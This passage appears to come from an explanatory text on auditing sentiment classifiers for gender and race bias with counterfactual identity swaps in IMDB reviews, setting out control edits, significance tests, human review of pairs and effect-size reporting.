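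### When the swapped word is part of the opinion

The swapped word can be part of the reviewer's opinion, as in the line about casting a man as Joan of Arc. This is especially likely in reviews of films about racism or remakes with a female cast. Here are three invented examples.

| Original | After the swap | Effect on the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| "Finally, a superhero film led by a woman." | "Finally, a superhero film led by a man." | Praise becomes sarcasm or a complaint |
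| "It shows what being Black in Mississippi meant in 1955." | "It shows what being White in Mississippi meant in 1955." | The subject changes, and perhaps the verdict |
| "An all-female cast can't save a script this lazy." | "An all-male cast can't save a script this lazy." | The remark is odd, but the verdict is the same |

Only the third pair clearly should get equal labels. Garg and colleagues call pairs that should get different predictions asymmetric counterfactuals, and they expected them to occur in sentiment analysis too. For toxicity, their rule of thumb was to concentrate on harmless comments, because an insult is more likely to depend on the group it names. There is no equivalent rule for sentiment, because a reviewer can mention a character's race as part of a compliment or a complaint.

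Forcing equal predictions on such pairs has a cost. Garg and colleagues trained a toxicity model with a penalty on any difference between the logits of a pair:

$$\text{loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \lambda \sum_{x} |g(x) - g(x')|$$

With a strong penalty, the model missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of them had an asymmetric counterpart. It also caught 20 toxic comments that the ordinary model had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterpart. A film-review classifier trained this way might stop distinguishing the two superhero lines.

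In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers whether it would be unfair for a toxicity classifier to treat an original comment and its edited version differently. Nine workers judged each of 240 pairs in which word lists had been used to change the gender, religion or race. A majority thought different treatment would be unfair in 97.5% of the pairs, as did 85.9% of individual answers. In a broader set of 500 pairs, which included rewrites by language models, the majority wanted equal treatment in 78.8%. In one of the exceptions, a complaint about a movie changes from "so old" to "so gay".

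Dorner and colleagues warn that people may agree less about other tasks. They also tried to automate the check with a BERT model, but at its standard setting it recognised only 29% of the pairs that deserved different treatment, so a sentiment study would still need human readers. The choice of readers may also matter. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) collected new judgments on the same kind of pairs to study how annotators' demographics affected their answers.

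Researchers who audit medical systems can sometimes settle the question in advance. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of gender bias in emergency triage, left out 22 cases, such as pregnancies and prostate complaints, in which changing the patient's gender makes no sense. A word search could remove reviews that contain "all-female" or "racism", but it wouldn't catch the superhero line.

### Seventy changed labels in a thousand reviews

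In a hypothetical test, an identity swap changes the label of 70 out of 1,000 reviews, and a matched control edit changes 60. The 7% flip rate would look like a serious problem without the control, but the swap changes only ten more labels than the control edit does.

Whether the difference of ten is more than chance depends on which reviews' predictions changed. Both edits are applied to the same reviews, so only reviews whose prediction changes under one edit and not the other are informative. If 40 predictions change under both edits, 30 change only after the identity swap and 20 only after the control. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. But if all 60 predictions that change after the control also change after the identity swap, the split is 10 to 0, with a p-value of 0.002. The difference is significant at the 5% level only if at least 55 predictions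 change under both edits. Readers can't tell whether it is significant if a study publishes only the two totals.

The next step is to look at the direction. Of the 70 labels that change after the identity swap, 40 turn negative and 30 turn positive. If each direction were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

$$p = 2\sum_{k=40}^{70}\binom{70}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{70} \approx 0.28$$

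which is no evidence of a common direction. It would take a split of 44 to 26 to reach significance. Even then, the control might explain it. If the 60 control changes divide in almost the same proportion, 34 negative and 26 positive, then editing a review tends to make it look slightly worse, whoever the review mentions.

The test also doesn't rule out a direction in the label changes. If four in seven changes are from positive to negative, a study needs about 380 changed labels for an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance. At a flip rate of 7%, that requires roughly 5,500 reviews, which the IMDB test half could supply. A study that compared scores instead of labels would need fewer reviews, as the results from the biographies suggest.

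Suppose human readers find that 50 identity swaps altered the reviewer's opinion, and 15 of these changed the predicted label. Removing all 50 leaves 55 label changes in 950 reviews, or 5.8%. If the control edit changed 57 labels in the same 950 reviews, or 6.0%, the identity swap no longer changes more labels than the control. The readers have to check all the pairs, or a random sample of them. If they checked only the 70 pairs whose labels changed, they would remove altered reviews from the numerator but leave those whose labels stayed the same in the denominator.

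### A test for IMDB reviews

No one seems to have published an IMDB experiment with all of these safeguards, though it would need no new reviews and only moderate computing. A sensible start would be about 5,000 reviews that name a fictional character or a little-known actor, so that the person's reputation has little effect on the prediction. Some should be lukewarm 5- and 6-star reviews from the dataset's unlabelled portion.

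For a gender test, each review would get at least 30 male and 30 female names, matched for frequency and number of tokens. This has the advantage that names can serve as their own control. Changing Daniel to Andrew disturbs the text about as much as changing Daniel to Laura, apart from the pronouns. If $A$ and $A'$ are different male names in the same review, and $B$ and $B'$ different female ones, the excess size is

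$$\overline{|f_A - f_B|} - \frac{1}{2}\Big(\overline{|f_A - f_{A'}|} + \overline{|f_B - f_{B'}|}\Big)$$

where the bars are averages over all such pairs of names. The expected value is zero if male and female names produce the same spread of scores.

The same idea would correct BiasFinder's counts. If a classifier labels half of a review's 30 male versions and half of its 30 female versions positive, 50% of the male–female pairs get different labels. But 225 of the 435 pairs of male versions, or 52%, also get different labels, so the results show no sign of a gender effect.

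Pronouns need a separate control, because changing Daniel to Laura also changes every "he" and "his". One option is to replace an equal number of neutral words, such as "film" or "began", in the male versions. The paraphrases in *Compared to What?* are less suitable here than in medicine. Rewording "wonderful" as "very good" changes the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to measure, so control edits to a review should not change the opinion words.

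Using several controls would also be wise. Acharyya and Priebe (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, point out that an ordinary statistical test can find a difference between two requests with the same meaning, so they compare against a collection of similar requests instead. If an identity swap moves scores more than changing "film" to "movie" but less than changing "began" to "started", its effect is within the ordinary range for synonym swaps.

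Tests of group words such as "White" should include a version with no group word, and Kohankhaki and colleagues also suggest a neutral placeholder. The version without a group word isn't perfectly neutral, because a model may treat it as describing the majority group or a mixture of groups.

The next step is to train a fine-tuned classifier at least five times, from different random starting points, and to run the unedited reviews through a prompted model several times. *EQUITRIAGE* measured the variation between runs of a prompted model by putting the same 500 cases through Gemini 3 Flash twice at a temperature of zero.

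At least three readers from different backgrounds should then read a random sample of the pairs, including control pairs, without knowing the predictions. They would say whether each edit changed the verdict on the film and whether the text still made sense. Control edits need this check as much as identity swaps do. When Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate SST-2 sentences before and after a synonym swap, only 85% were clearly positive both times or clearly negative both times.

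The results should give the direction and the size separately, each beside its control, in logits as well as scores. A p-value is no substitute for either. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) sets out a procedure that reports how far the answers moved apart from whether the movement is significant. Standardised effects can mislead as well. A common one divides the mean shift by the standard deviation of the shifts:

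$$d_z = \frac{\overline{\Delta}}{\text{SD}(\Delta)}$$

If every review's score drops by almost exactly 0.001, $d_z$ is huge although the drop is trivial. In small samples, random variation can also produce a nonzero $d_z$ when the edit has no effect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one detail, such as gender, in the profiles of 100 simulated survey respondents, and estimated that random variation between runs alone would give an average absolute $d_z$ of about 0.09. It therefore also reported the shift as a share of the spread among real people. For IMDB, the natural equivalent is the spread of scores among unedited reviews with the same star rating.

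The margins of error should come from resampling the names as well as the reviews. Publishing every score would let others see whether an average shift comes from all the reviews or from a few dozen.
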